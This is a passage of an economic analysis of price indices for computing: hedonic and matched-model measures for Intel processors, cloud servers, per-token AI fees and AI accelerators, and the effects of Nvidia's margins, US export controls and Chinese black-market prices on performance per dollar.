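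The error comes from the turbo feature, which raises the price a lot but speed only a little. Because the regression leaves out turbo, it attributes the feature's price premium to speed and values each unit of speed at $4.13, although a unit gained through a higher clock rate is worth $4.00. Over 500 units, the extra 13 cents per unit adds up to $65, which the regression counts as a further fall in price.

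The factor of 7.5 reflects an error of less than 1% of the price, because the average chip in the simulation costs about $8,600. The direction of the error also depends on the numbers that Flamm chose. If no chip had the turbo feature, the speed-only regression would value a unit of speed at $3.50 and show a price rise of about $240. The simulation shows that leaving out characteristics can distort an index badly when true price changes are small. The three chips with equal speed and very different prices are better evidence for the claim that leaving out characteristics exaggerated the fall in Intel's prices.

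### List prices and the prices buyers paid

Flamm also built his own indices, using Intel's price lists for 1996 to 2014 and retail prices from American online shops for 2001 to 2010. His regressions control for more than ten characteristics and include a dummy variable for each chip design.

| Yearly price fall | Hedonic, list prices | Matched-model, list prices | Hedonic, retail prices | Matched-model, retail prices | PPI |
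|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2001 – Apr 2004 | 50% | 49% | 40% | 36% | 47% |
| Apr 2004 – Jan 2006 | 10% | 11% | 5% | 11% | 25% |
| Jan 2006 – Jan 2009 | 35% | 32% | 20% | 24% | 29% |
| Jan 2009 – Nov 2010 | 13% | 6% | 16% | 11% | 11% |
| Nov 2010 – Jul 2014 | 4% | 2% | – | – | 4% |

All five series slow down after 2004, recover for a while and slow again. Flamm takes this as evidence that the underlying technology was improving more slowly.

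The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Under static pricing, a hedonic index and a matched-model index should diverge, yet Flamm's two indices nearly agree after 2010, probably because of the dummies for chip designs. When a new design goes on sale, its chips appear only in the second month of the comparison, so the dummy for that design absorbs any effect its arrival has on the price of performance. In the next comparison, the new chips have prices in both months, but under static pricing those prices have not changed. The index can then pick up improvements only from chips that join a design already on sale. Flamm has good reason to control for design, since it affects both performance and cost, but when a design is new, the control can't separate better quality from a lower price.

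Flamm tested for hidden discounts by comparing the retail and list prices of 163 Intel desktop processors as they aged, using data from 2000 to 2010. Retail prices fell by about 0.6% for each month a chip was on sale, or 7% a year, even if its list price stayed the same, so older chips sold at a discount that the list did not show. The discount did not grow faster after 2006, which it would have done if Intel's list prices had begun to diverge from market prices around then.

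This test covers only boxed processors, the kind sold through shops and distributors, which were about 20% of Intel's volume. There are no public data on what large computer makers paid. Flamm's retail data also end in 2010, before list prices froze almost completely and before most of the period in which Byrne and colleagues found a 42% fall.

The evidence on large customers is from earlier years. A European antitrust investigation found that before 2006 Intel gave some computer makers large discounts even on its newest chips, at times in return for buying only from Intel. If those discounts ended, the prices these companies paid fell more slowly than list prices, and an index of early list prices would overstate the decline over the period when they ended. Hidden discounts can therefore bias the index of Byrne and colleagues as well as the PPI.

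Flamm and the Bureau's economists also object that an index using only the first four quarters relies on prices from before most of the chips were sold. Intel's own economic expert testified that production of a new processor stays low for the first three to five quarters. But the Bureau also used early prices when it found a 9% fall, so the choice of characteristics explains most of the dispute.

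### Which method works with few products

In Adams and Sawyer's simulations based on late-2017 prices, the plain time-dummy regression was the most accurate hedonic method for small samples. Nobody knows the true price change in a real market, so they simulated one. For each of four pairs of quarters between 2012 and 2017, they described three groups of Intel chips: those about to leave the market, those newly arrived and those on sale throughout. They generated a population a thousand times the size of the real one, calculated each index on it and treated the result as a target. Then they drew samples of realistic size and measured how far each index fell from the target.

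The plain regression also did best among the hedonic methods in the other three pairs of quarters, with one tie. It came closer to the targets set by rival methods than those methods did. Separate terms for chips entering and leaving the simulated market describe it better, but in a small sample the noise from estimating them outweighs that benefit.

The matched-model index did better than expected between the second and third quarters of 2014, when the hedonic targets showed prices falling by only about 1%. An index that always shows zero change was closer to three of the four targets than any hedonic method was. Hedonic regressions are most useful when prices move by more than the regression's error, and AI chips change enough between generations to meet that condition.

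Adams and Sawyer could not say which target was the true one, because that depends on assumptions about what buyers value. The targets differed by at most about half a percentage point in any quarter. However, all of their regressions used the same eight characteristics, and the choice of characteristics caused the gap between 9% and 45% in the dispute over Intel.

### Cloud servers

Cloud providers rent out virtual machines, which are shares of a server with a set amount of processing power, memory and storage. The posted prices of these machines are static too. In a 2023 study, the Bureau's economists fitted time-dummy regressions to hourly prices at Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the second quarter of 2017 to the second quarter of 2019.

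Amazon's measured price was unchanged in six of the eight quarterly comparisons. It changed only when services entered or left the list, falling 2.9% around the start of 2018 and rising 6.9% in late 2018. The standard errors are four to five percentage points, so neither change is reliably different from zero. Google changed no products or prices for nearly two years. Over the two years, Microsoft's quality-adjusted prices rose about 3% if the regression used the processors' basic clock speed and about 8% if it used their maximum clock speed.

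In November 2017 Amazon launched a new generation of virtual machines and said they performed 14% better than the old ones at the same price, equivalent to a 12% price cut for customers who switched. The measured fall was only 2.9%, partly because the old machines stayed on the list at their old prices and the regression, which had no sales figures, counted every listing equally.

The Bureau also did the study because Amazon had, by 2021, dropped the unit it published for its own machines, which was the Bureau's preferred measure of performance. Regressions using the specifications of the underlying processors gave similar results for Amazon, with a fall of 3.5% and a rise of 7.3%. The Bureau presented the models as an option for the PPI but had not yet adopted them.

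An earlier index showed much faster declines. Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, in *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, estimated prices for Amazon's computing, database and storage services and found that all three began falling at double-digit yearly rates at the start of 2014. A summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Explosive Growth and Plummeting Prices in the Cloud* (2018), dates those declines to 2014–2016. The price of processing fell more slowly over a longer period, roughly halving between 2009 and the end of 2016, or about 9% a year, according to a draft of the same study cited in the Technology Policy Institute's *Cloud Computing Co Invention for the Masses* (2020).

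Slides from the Bureau of Labor Statistics describe this method as very close to the Bureau's own, with unweighted regressions on neighbouring quarters and Amazon's performance unit as the measure of speed. The slowdown from double-digit falls before 2017 to almost none afterwards is therefore probably a real change in posted prices. Neither study shows what large customers paid under contract.

### AI services sold by the token

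The newest application of hedonic indices is to the fees that AI companies charge per token. Zhu found that between January 2025 and July 2026 these fees fell by 0.07 a year in logs when measured by matched models, and by 0.51 when measured by the hedonic index. Static pricing explains most of the gap, as it does for Intel's chips.

Quality is harder to measure for AI models than for processors. Zhu combined 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into a single capability figure for each of 782 models. The estimated price trend depends on how the regression handles the error in these figures. Zhu's main method draws a range of plausible values for each model. The added noise weakens the estimated link between capability and price, so the trend is adjusted less for improvements in quality and the measured fall is slower. Taking the capability figures at face value gives a fall of 0.89 a year, and a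 standard correction for the error gives 0.75. Without the six benchmarks that models may have seen in training, all three estimates drop to between 0.34 and 0.38.

The index also fell unevenly over time. Almost two-thirds of the drop in September 2025 came from two small, cheap OpenAI models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. Because the series is so short, the fitted trend depends on which launches it includes. Starting one month later lowers the yearly rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

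Buyers care about the cost of finishing a task, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses. Zhu could not establish that this cost had fallen at constant capability. The test was weak because Zhu had only one measurement of token counts, from mid-2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months.

Zhu's index measures the price of a service, not of hardware. A provider's cost per token depends on the price of its chips, the size of the model, the efficiency of the software and how many customers share each chip, and the fee includes a profit margin that can be negative. The index also holds constant what the model can do, so it falls if a company trains a better model and serves it on the same chips at the same fee. Zhu's interval of 0.11 to 0.89 is also too wide to check the hardware trend. Epoch AI's estimate for chips since 2023, 45% a year before inflation, is 0.37 in logs, well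 inside that interval.

### AI accelerators

AI accelerators appear to have no published hedonic index. Zhu reviews price studies of computers, microprocessors, cloud services and AI models, but names none of accelerators. Epoch AI, AI Impacts, and Del Sozzo and colleagues all divide speed by price, which fixes β at 1.

The dispute over Intel suggests that an accelerator index would have to avoid dummy variables for chip designs. They would distort the index even more than they distorted Flamm's regressions. Nvidia brings out a new design with nearly every generation, and a launch-price series records each chip only once, so the dummies would absorb almost the whole price trend.

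The estimate of β would matter most. Nvidia's B200 does about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the H100, which came out two years earlier, and at $40,000 it cost 18% more. With β at 1, the quality-adjusted price fell 31% a year. It fell 21% a year with β at 0.7, the value that buyers put on extra performance in Triplett's example, and 48% a year with β at 1.6, the estimate for Intel's processors with the many-program score.

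## Purchase prices of data-centre chips, weighted by sales

A launch-price trend gives a chip that sold a few thousand units the same weight as one that sold millions, and it ignores the discounts that large buyers negotiate. The 49% growth rate published by Epoch AI in 2026 comes from a series that deals with both problems. It uses estimates of what buyers paid for 24 AI accelerators and weights each chip by its sales in every quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025:

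performance per dollar in quarter Q = Σ TPPᵢ × uᵢ(Q) / Σ pᵢ × uᵢ(Q)

Here TPPᵢ is the total processing performance of chip i in bit-operations per second, uᵢ(Q) is the number sold in the quarter and pᵢ is the price in constant 2025 dollars. The numerator is the total peak computing power sold in the quarter, and the denominator is the total spending on it. The ratio is the average performance per dollar of the chips, weighted by each chip's share of spending.

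On this measure, the average dollar bought 560 billion bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1,400 billion in late 2025. A fitted exponential trend grows 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3).

### Growth in steps

The growth was far from steady. Epoch AI puts it at about 6% a year until mid-2024 and at roughly 100% a year afterwards, when Nvidia's Blackwell generation replaced the H100. Most buyers get Blackwell chips as the GB200 or its 2025 update, the GB300, in racks that hold 72 of them. The published quarterly data show how closely the average followed the changeover (performance per dollar is relative to an H100 at its 2025 price):

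| Quarter | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Blackwell share of spending | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2023 Q4 | 15.5 | 0% | 0.89 |
| 2024 Q3 | 32.4 | 0% | 1.03 |
| 2024 Q4 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q1 | 42.0 | 47% | 1.60 |
| 2025 Q2 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q3 | 50.9 | 72% | 2.27 |
| 2025 Q4 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

The sales-weighted average rose 22% to 25% in each of the first three Blackwell quarters, 16% in the fourth, and less than 3% in the fifth, once most of the spending had moved to Blackwell.

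| Basis for the growth rate | Growth a year | Doubling time | Gain if it lasted five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 | 6% | 12 years | 1.3-fold |
| Mid-2024 to end of 2025 | 100% | 1 year | 32-fold |
| Line fitted to all twelve quarters | 49% | 1.7 years | 7.3-fold |
| First quarter compared with last | 40% | 2.1 years | 5.4-fold |

Neither half is a sensible forecast on its own, because the first stops just before a new generation arrives and the second covers little except its arrival. A fair average needs several complete generations, and three years of data contain about one. The improvement also varies between generations. The H100 offered about 27% more performance per dollar than the A100 in early 2023, while the GB200 offered about 90% more than the H100 in late 2024.

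The last row of the table uses only the two end points. Its rate is lower than the fitted rate because a least-squares line responds most to changes near the middle of its window, which is when Blackwell arrived.

Some of the late rise also comes from counting 4-bit arithmetic. Total processing performance scores a chip on its best number format, and the GB300 does about 55% more bit-operations per second on 4-bit numbers than on 8-bit ones. Few buyers in 2025 could use this advantage in training. Scoring the GB300 on its 8-bit speed lowers the fitted growth to about 40% a year, and reduces the average's rise between the second and fourth quarters of 2025 from 18% to 6%.

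### The same chip and the average dollar

A matched-model index built from the same data falls much more slowly. Epoch AI assumes a fixed price for every chip except the H100, which it puts at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. The H100's price therefore falls about 7% a year, or 9% to 10% after inflation. An index covering every chip on sale, weighted by spending, would fall only about 4% a year before inflation, because Epoch AI holds the other prices constant.

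The 49% yearly rise in performance per dollar equals a 33% yearly fall in the price of performance. The 49% and the 7% are both correct, given the assumed prices. The 7% is how much cheaper the H100 became, which matters to a company valuing the H100s it already owns or to a buyer whose software and buildings suit only that chip. The 49% is how much more computing the industry's average dollar bought, which analysts need to turn a spending forecast into a compute forecast. In constant dollars, the H100 offered 21% more performance per dollar in 2025 than in 2023, while the industry's average dollar bought 135% more, mainly because buyers had moved to newer chips.

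The H100's price did not fall far enough to compete with Blackwell. To match the GB200's performance per dollar in 2025, an H100 would have had to sell for about $15,000. Instead, it mostly left the market, and quarterly spending on it and the similar H200 fell from $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. As with the personal computers Pakes studied, a matched-model index does not record the further price fall that the older product would have needed to stay competitive.

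### Estimating what buyers paid

Chip makers don't publish what their customers pay. Epoch AI therefore estimates prices from press reports of deals, statements by executives and the value of known orders. When it has only a price range, it takes the geometric mean.

| Chip | Assumed price range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | analyst and press reports |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | the same, plus Nvidia's disclosed sales |
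| GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | rack prices, less networking |
| GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | GB200 range plus 10% to 20% |
| AMD MI300X | $10,000–15,000 | press and bank reports |
| Google TPU v6e | $3,400–5,000 | production cost plus the supplier's margin |
| Google TPU v7 | $9,800–14,700 | production cost plus the supplier's margin |

The evidence is best for the H100. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation, Hopper, for $100 billion outside China. This works out at $25,000 each, though both figures look rounded. Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's accounts that the revenue was about $126 billion, which fits an average nearer $30,000.

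The 7% yearly fall is uncertain because the price ranges are so wide. Prices would have fallen 21% a year if they went from the top of the 2023 range to the bottom of the 2025 range, and risen 5% a year if they went from the bottom to the top. Nvidia also doesn't report the H100 separately from the H200, which is an H100 with more and better memory. The H200 costs about $1,000 more to make and, at Nvidia's usual margin, would sell for about $4,000 more. If it made up most sales from late 2024, as one analyst expected, the price of an unchanged H100 fell faster than 7% a year.

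AMD's prices depend heavily on the customer. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites a report that Microsoft paid about $10,000 for an MI300X, the bottom of the chip's price range. It gives a wide range for the later MI325X, $10,000 to $20,000, because weak demand led to discounts for the largest cloud companies. Its estimate for the MI300A is the cost of the El Capitan supercomputer divided by the number of chips in it.

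Epoch AI also uses its chip prices to estimate Nvidia's unit sales. Nvidia reports revenue but not units, so Epoch AI splits the revenue among chip types and divides each part by that chip's assumed price. Total spending is therefore based on reported revenue, but an error in price changes the estimated number of chips. If the assumed price is 10% too high, the estimates of chips sold and their computing power are both 9% too low.

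Huang's disclosure can be used to check this. He gave a figure equivalent to 3 million Blackwell chips shipped by October 2025, compared with 2.5 million in the model. For Hopper, he gave 4 million, compared with 4.3 million in the model. If his counts and the model's revenue split are both right, buyers paid about 15% less per Blackwell chip and about 8% more per Hopper chip than Epoch AI assumes. Those prices would raise the fitted growth from 49% to about 60% a year. Epoch AI suggests that it may instead have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, or that cheaper Blackwell variants explain part of the gap.

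The 90% interval of 36% to 66% comes from resampling, so it probably reflects the scatter of the twelve quarterly points but not errors like these, which would shift a whole generation of chips at once.

The method also keeps one price for each chip except the H100, so it would miss price rises that a shortage caused for the others. If Nvidia charged a scarcity premium on the GB200, for example, the model would attribute the extra revenue to chips that were never made, and performance per dollar would appear unchanged.

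Rack-scale products will make these estimates harder. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). But Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average selling price (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

### Chips that Google and Amazon buy for themselves

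Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so until recently those chips had no sale price. Epoch AI instead uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners as the price. Google's partner, Broadcom, turns Google's design into a finished chip and arranges production. Epoch AI estimates that a TPU v6e costs Broadcom $1,600 to $1,900 to make, and that Google pays about $4,100, which includes Broadcom's gross margin of around 60%. For Amazon's Trainium2, Epoch AI uses an analyst's estimate of about $4,000.

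The price Google pays Broadcom is the right one for working out how much compute Google's own budget buys, except that it leaves out what Google spends on design. It overstates the chips' value relative to Nvidia's, because Nvidia's price includes the designer's profit as well as the manufacturer's. At the Broadcom price, the TPU v6e offered 2.5 times the GB300's performance per dollar in late 2025. If Google sold it for about $10,000, keeping 60% of the price as its margin after paying Broadcom, that advantage would disappear. A 47% margin would remove the advantage of Amazon's Trainium2.

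The other chips have little effect on the growth rate. The same fit gives 48% a year when applied only to the five Nvidia lines listed separately in Epoch AI's data. The level in late 2025 is about 8% lower without the other chips.

That could change if Google's and Amazon's chips take a larger share of spending, because the average would then rise without any chip becoming cheaper or better. The average could also fall, because Google and Broadcom have begun selling TPUs directly to outside customers. The series doesn't yet include those sales, which would presumably enter at a higher price.

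Sales of TPUs and Trainium chips are less certain than sales of Nvidia's chips. In one revision of its TPU model, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing power sold by 36% and its estimate of the cost by less than 3%. In their 2025 documentation, You and colleagues assumed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon later reported 1.4 million. The Trainium2 accounts for so little spending that even an error of this size barely changes the overall average.

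### Margins and production cost

Nvidia's margin is so large that the purchase price is a poor guide to what a chip costs to make. The analyst estimate of $3,320 for making an H100 is about 11% of the 2023 price, which implies a margin of about 89%. The research firm SemiAnalysis similarly put the H100's gross margin above 85%. If the production cost halved and Nvidia passed on the whole saving, the price would fall by $1,660, or less than 6%. If Nvidia kept the saving, a price series would show no change even though the chip had become much cheaper to make.

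By contrast, margins seem to have narrowed in the move from the H100 to Blackwell. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make and has about 2.5 times the H100's performance, so production cost per unit of performance fell about 23%. The purchase price per unit of performance fell by about half, from $30,000 for one H100 to about $15,000 for the equivalent share of a GB200. Taken at face value, these figures imply that most of the buyers' gain came from a thinner margin on each chip rather than cheaper manufacturing.

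That conclusion is shaky, because the two production costs come from different analysts. The B200 figure is the middle of a range from $5,700 to $7,300. Epoch AI had to assume what share of processor dies work (40% to 70%) and what share of finished packages pass testing (65% to 95%), and each failed package also wastes its memory. Nvidia's company-wide margin doesn't show a collapse either, since it was nearly the same in late 2026 as in late 2024. But it also covers servers, networking and other products, so the margin on chips could have changed even though the overall margin barely did.

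If the trend did depend on thinner margins, it can't continue that way indefinitely, but a single large price cut is still possible. If Nvidia's chip-level margin fell from 80% to the 60% that Broadcom earns on TPUs, its prices would halve with no change in the chips. That equals 1.7 years of growth at the fitted rate.

For now, prices are going up. Nvidia told customers in August 2026 that it would charge over 15% more for some systems shipped from early 2027, including Vera Rubin and Blackwell, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). In *Nvidia says it's raising some prices more than 15%*, Morganbesser (2026) attributes the increase to the cost of memory.

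Nvidia's forecasts fit that explanation. It expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter to January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That implies about 13% more cost per dollar of sales. If costs stayed at that level, a 15% price rise would bring the margin back to about 75%. Nvidia would then be protecting its percentage margin by adding about four dollars to the price for each extra dollar of cost. Chip buyers would therefore pay several times any scarcity premium that memory makers charge.

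On a trend of 49% a year, a 15% price rise cancels about four months of progress.

### Asking and resale prices

Smaller buyers face higher prices than the ones in Epoch AI's series. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* tracks the median price that dealers ask for a complete air-cooled server with eight Nvidia GPUs. Hashrate Index belongs to Luxor, a company that serves Bitcoin miners. Its opening figures were:

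| Eight-GPU server | Median asking price | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| B300, new | $544,280 | $68,035 |
| H100, new | $324,438 | $40,555 |
| H100, refurbished | $246,000 | $30,750 |

These are advertised prices, not the prices of completed sales. Dealers' prices for the same type of server differ by a factor of about 1.7. The index keeps each listing at its last price until the dealer changes it, so the index will lag when market prices change quickly, and outdated listings can distort it.

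The asking prices are higher than Epoch AI's partly because they include the rest of the server. A bare board with eight new H100s was offered for $179,000, or about $22,400 per GPU, which is below Epoch AI's $26,000. Asking prices for whole servers are about 1.6 times Epoch AI's estimates for both the H100 and the B300 generations, so they still support the measured gain from one generation to the next.

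The opening figures don't show whether asking prices rose in 2026, because they give only one price for each type of server. In an earlier collection of public listings, Epoch AI found H100 servers at around $35,000 per GPU, with no clear trend. The Hashrate Index median is 16% higher. The difference is consistent with a rise, but the two samples cover different dealers and configurations. The servers also contain ordinary memory, which has become much more expensive, so the price of the GPUs themselves may not have risen.

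The broker Barkr publishes one of the few hedonic price indexes for AI chips, covering second-hand GPUs. The index rose from 100 in July 2024 to 113.9 in June 2025 and 118.2 in March 2026, after a sharp jump that month. Barkr attributes the rise partly to demand for running AI models and for chips with more memory. As a broker, Barkr has an interest in rising prices, and the index relies partly on its private records. Epoch AI's H100 price, by contrast, fell from $28,000 to $26,000 between 2024 and 2025. Both may be accurate, since large customers buying new chips under contract pay different prices from smaller ones buying second-hand. Correcting the H100 price alone would barely affect the 49% trend, because the H100 accounted for only about 10% of spending by 2025. If buyers had paid 15% more than Epoch AI assumes for every chip in 2025, the fitted growth would be about 40% a year.

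## Export controls and separate national markets

Since 2022 the United States has restricted which countries can buy the best AI chips, mainly to keep them out of China. A Chinese company can buy a weaker chip designed to meet the rules, pay smugglers for a better one, buy from a Chinese maker such as Huawei, or rent computers abroad. Nvidia's American prices are a poor guide to what the first three options cost.

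### What the rules restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, first controlled exports of AI chips in October 2022 and revised the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the 2022 rule covered chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800 trillion bit-operations per second and chip-to-chip links of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 and H100 met both thresholds, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had nearly the same processors but slower links. The 2023 revision banned those too, and Nvidia turned to the H20, which has a much slower processor.

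In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to extend licensing worldwide through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Trump administration declined to enforce it and rescinded most of it in November 2026.

The United States loosened its export rules for China in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider licences case by case for chips below 21,000 trillion bit-operations per second, including Nvidia's H200. Exporters must certify that shipments to China will not exceed half of those to American customers and will not delay American orders. The US government also takes 25% of the sales revenue. To receive the same amount per chip after this cut, Nvidia would have to charge Chinese buyers a third more than other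 customers.

Official H200 shipments to China had resumed only on a small scale by September, according to Fadilpasic (2026) in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*. China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) reported that Beijing was hesitant to buy.

In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) made the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there eligible for a licence exception. In November it began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, also describes a new limit under which a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence for its chips if it provides Chinese companies with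 more than 12 million trillion bit-operations per second, the capacity of about 2,400 A100s or 300 B200s.

### Why prices separate

In an open market, traders buy a chip where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which keeps the price difference close to the cost of shipping. An export control makes that trade illegal, so the difference can grow to cover the cost and risk of smuggling. If enforcement stops most smugglers, the price in the restricted market can rise further, up to what the most eager buyers will pay.

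Legal chips can also sell at different prices in different markets, because a chip made for a restricted market competes only with what buyers there can get. The H20's performance per dollar was about a third of the H100's, and few customers with access to both would have chosen it. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies still spent more than $4 billion on H20s in each of two consecutive quarters.

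### What the H20 did to the average

These purchases lowered Epoch AI's sales-weighted average of performance per dollar. Leaving out any one chip multiplies the average by

(1 − c) / (1 − s)

where s is the chip's share of spending and c its share of the computing power sold. In the third quarter of 2024, the H20 took $3.41 billion of the $32.4 billion that buyers spent, or 10.5%, and supplied 3.2% of the computing power. Leaving it out therefore multiplies the average by 0.968 / 0.895, a rise of about 8%. Repeating the calculation for other quarters shows the effect growing and then vanishing (performance per dollar is relative to an H100 at its 2025 price):

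| Quarter | H20 share of spending | Average with H20 | Average without H20 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q4 | 0% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0% |
| 2024 Q1 | 8% | 0.94 | 1.00 | 6% |
| 2024 Q3 | 11% | 1.03 | 1.12 | 8% |
| 2025 Q1 | 11% | 1.60 | 1.75 | 9% |
| 2025 Q2 | 4% | 1.96 | 2.04 | 4% |
| 2025 Q3 | 0.4% | 2.27 | 2.28 | 0.4% |
| 2025 Q4 | 0% | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0% |

H20 sales collapsed in 2025 after Washington restricted that chip too. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Nvidia had recorded no chip sales to China in its second quarter. The average rose 42% between the first and third quarters of 2025, but only 30% with the H20 excluded. About a quarter of the rise (in logs) was therefore a composition effect.

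The H20's arrival had held the average down in the same way. From the end of 2023 to the third quarter of 2024, the average rose 16%, compared with 25% without the H20. Export policy therefore partly caused the long flat stretch before Blackwell.

The two distortions nearly cancel in the full three-year fit because H20 sales occurred near the middle of the window. Removing the chip raises fitted growth only from 49% to about 51% a year. The effect is larger over shorter windows. From the third quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, growth was 91% a year with the H20 and 79% without it.

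The same could happen with the H200. If Chinese buyers had bought H200s at the price other customers paid, and those purchases had made up 5% of the world's chip spending in late 2025, the average would have been about 3% lower.

### The gap between restricted and unrestricted chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated the possible effect of the January 2026 change by comparing the B300, the most powerful chip in their data, with the best Nvidia chip that China could legally import. The B300 has 23.6 times the total processing performance of the H20. Approving the H200 could reduce that ratio to 3.54.

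The comparison assumes that the controls work and that no company outside their reach sells anything comparable. The second assumption is doubtful because the study itself describes the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C. Counting that chip would make the gap before the rule change a little over 3.54, far below 23.6. But Huawei lacked volume, as its production capacity in 2025 was about 5% of Nvidia's. Approving the H200 could therefore greatly increase the number of good chips in China while barely improving the best chip available there.

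Both ratios also compare single chips at peak speed and leave out memory. They use the B300's 4-bit speed, and on 8-bit numbers they fall to about 15 and 2.3.

For a buyer who can link many chips together, the gap in performance per dollar matters more. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the B300 delivers 5.16 times the performance per dollar of the H20 and 2.57 times that of the H200. If Nvidia passed the government's 25% share on to Chinese customers, the B300's advantage over the H200 would rise to about 3.4 times. All these figures describe what the rules allowed China to buy, which in 2026 was quite different from what it bought.

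### Prices on the unofficial market

Smuggled chips already sold at a premium at the start of 2026, and that premium grew quickly. Early in the year, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* cited a South China Morning Post figure of around $330,000 for a server with eight H200s. On 30 April, Pan, Mo and Chen reported for Reuters that the price of a B300 server had nearly doubled to about 7 million yuan ($1 million). Four industry sources attributed the rise to strong demand and a crackdown on smuggling that had dried up supply.

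In June the Financial Times published prices from Chinese chip traders, which reached other outlets through OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market* and Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*:

| Product | Earlier price (yuan) | Price in June 2026 (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| DGX B300 server, eight chips | 4 million, six months before | over 8 million ($1.1 million) |
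| RTX 6000 Pro workstation card | about 50,000, start of 2026 | up to 130,000 |
| A100 server | about a third of the June price, late 2025 | up to 600,000 ($82,000) |

The size of the premium depends on the American price used for comparison. The Financial Times put the usual American price of a DGX B300 at about $400,000, which makes the Chinese price 1.4 times as high at the start of the period and 2.75 times as high at the end. Hashrate Index found a median dealer asking price of $544,280 for a new B300 server, which makes the Chinese price almost the same at the start and twice as high by June. The Chinese price doubled whichever American price is used. Performance per dollar for a buyer in China therefore halved in six months, which cancels 1.7 years of progress at Epoch AI's fitted rate.

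Prices of old chips rose even faster than those of new ones. A B300 has about 11 times the total processing performance of an A100, but in June a B300 server cost about 13 times as much as an A100 server. If both servers held eight chips, the five-year-old A100 offered slightly more peak performance per dollar than the B300, the newest chip Chinese buyers could find. Buyers who badly needed computing power had evidently bid up whatever was available, as miners did with graphics cards in 2021.

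### How far to trust these prices

The Reuters and Financial Times figures are the best available, because two newsrooms relying on traders and industry sources reported similar prices within two months. They are good evidence that smuggled B300s cost at least twice the American price by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence of a trend, because anonymous sellers quoted the prices, nobody recorded quantities, and reporters tend to look for prices when prices are moving. A smuggled server may also lack the warranty and support that come with a legal one.

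A figure from November shows how easily such a series can become unreliable. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, gave $2.8 million as the black-market price of a B300 rack, while Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, described the same sum as a markup. Even if it was the price, a rack can hold several servers. The price per server had risen to about two and a half times its June level if the rack held one eight-chip server, but had fallen by more than a third if it held four.

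A tighter rule could raise or lower unofficial prices. The spring crackdown raised prices by cutting off smugglers. After the November rule on remote access, however, thousands of B300s reportedly went up for resale (Stan, 2026, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). These sales could lower prices if the chips reach Chinese buyers.

### One index or several

Epoch AI's world average measures how much computing power the industry's total spending bought. The H20 belongs in that average because Chinese companies paid those prices. The average misses the smugglers' markup, since it values each chip at about what Nvidia charged its first buyer, but the error is small. Chips smuggled into China in 2025 were reportedly worth a billion dollars or more, against about $196 billion of total spending in Epoch AI's data. Doubling the price of $1 billion worth of chips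 would lower the year's average by about 0.5%, and ten times as much smuggling would lower it by about 5%.

An index for unrestricted markets is better for tracking the technology or forecasting what American laboratories can train. Leaving out the H20 nearly produces such an index. However, the published data group the A800, H800 and Chinese makers' chips with AMD's and most of Google's, so outsiders can't remove them separately. Smuggled chips also count as ordinary sales in the country that first bought them.

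Measuring China's own progress requires a Chinese index, which is by far the hardest to build. An index limited to Nvidia chips that China could import legally would show almost no trend. If Nvidia charged the same for the H800 as for the H100, a Chinese buyer got about 0.82 on Epoch AI's scale in late 2023. The switch to the H20 cut that to 0.31, a fall of more than 60%. H20 sales then stopped, leaving a gap, and an H200 would give about 0.75 if the 25% charge were passed on to the buyer. A doubling time fitted to those numbers would reflect changes in American policy. It would also omit Huawei's chips and the unofficial market, for which nobody has reliable quantities.

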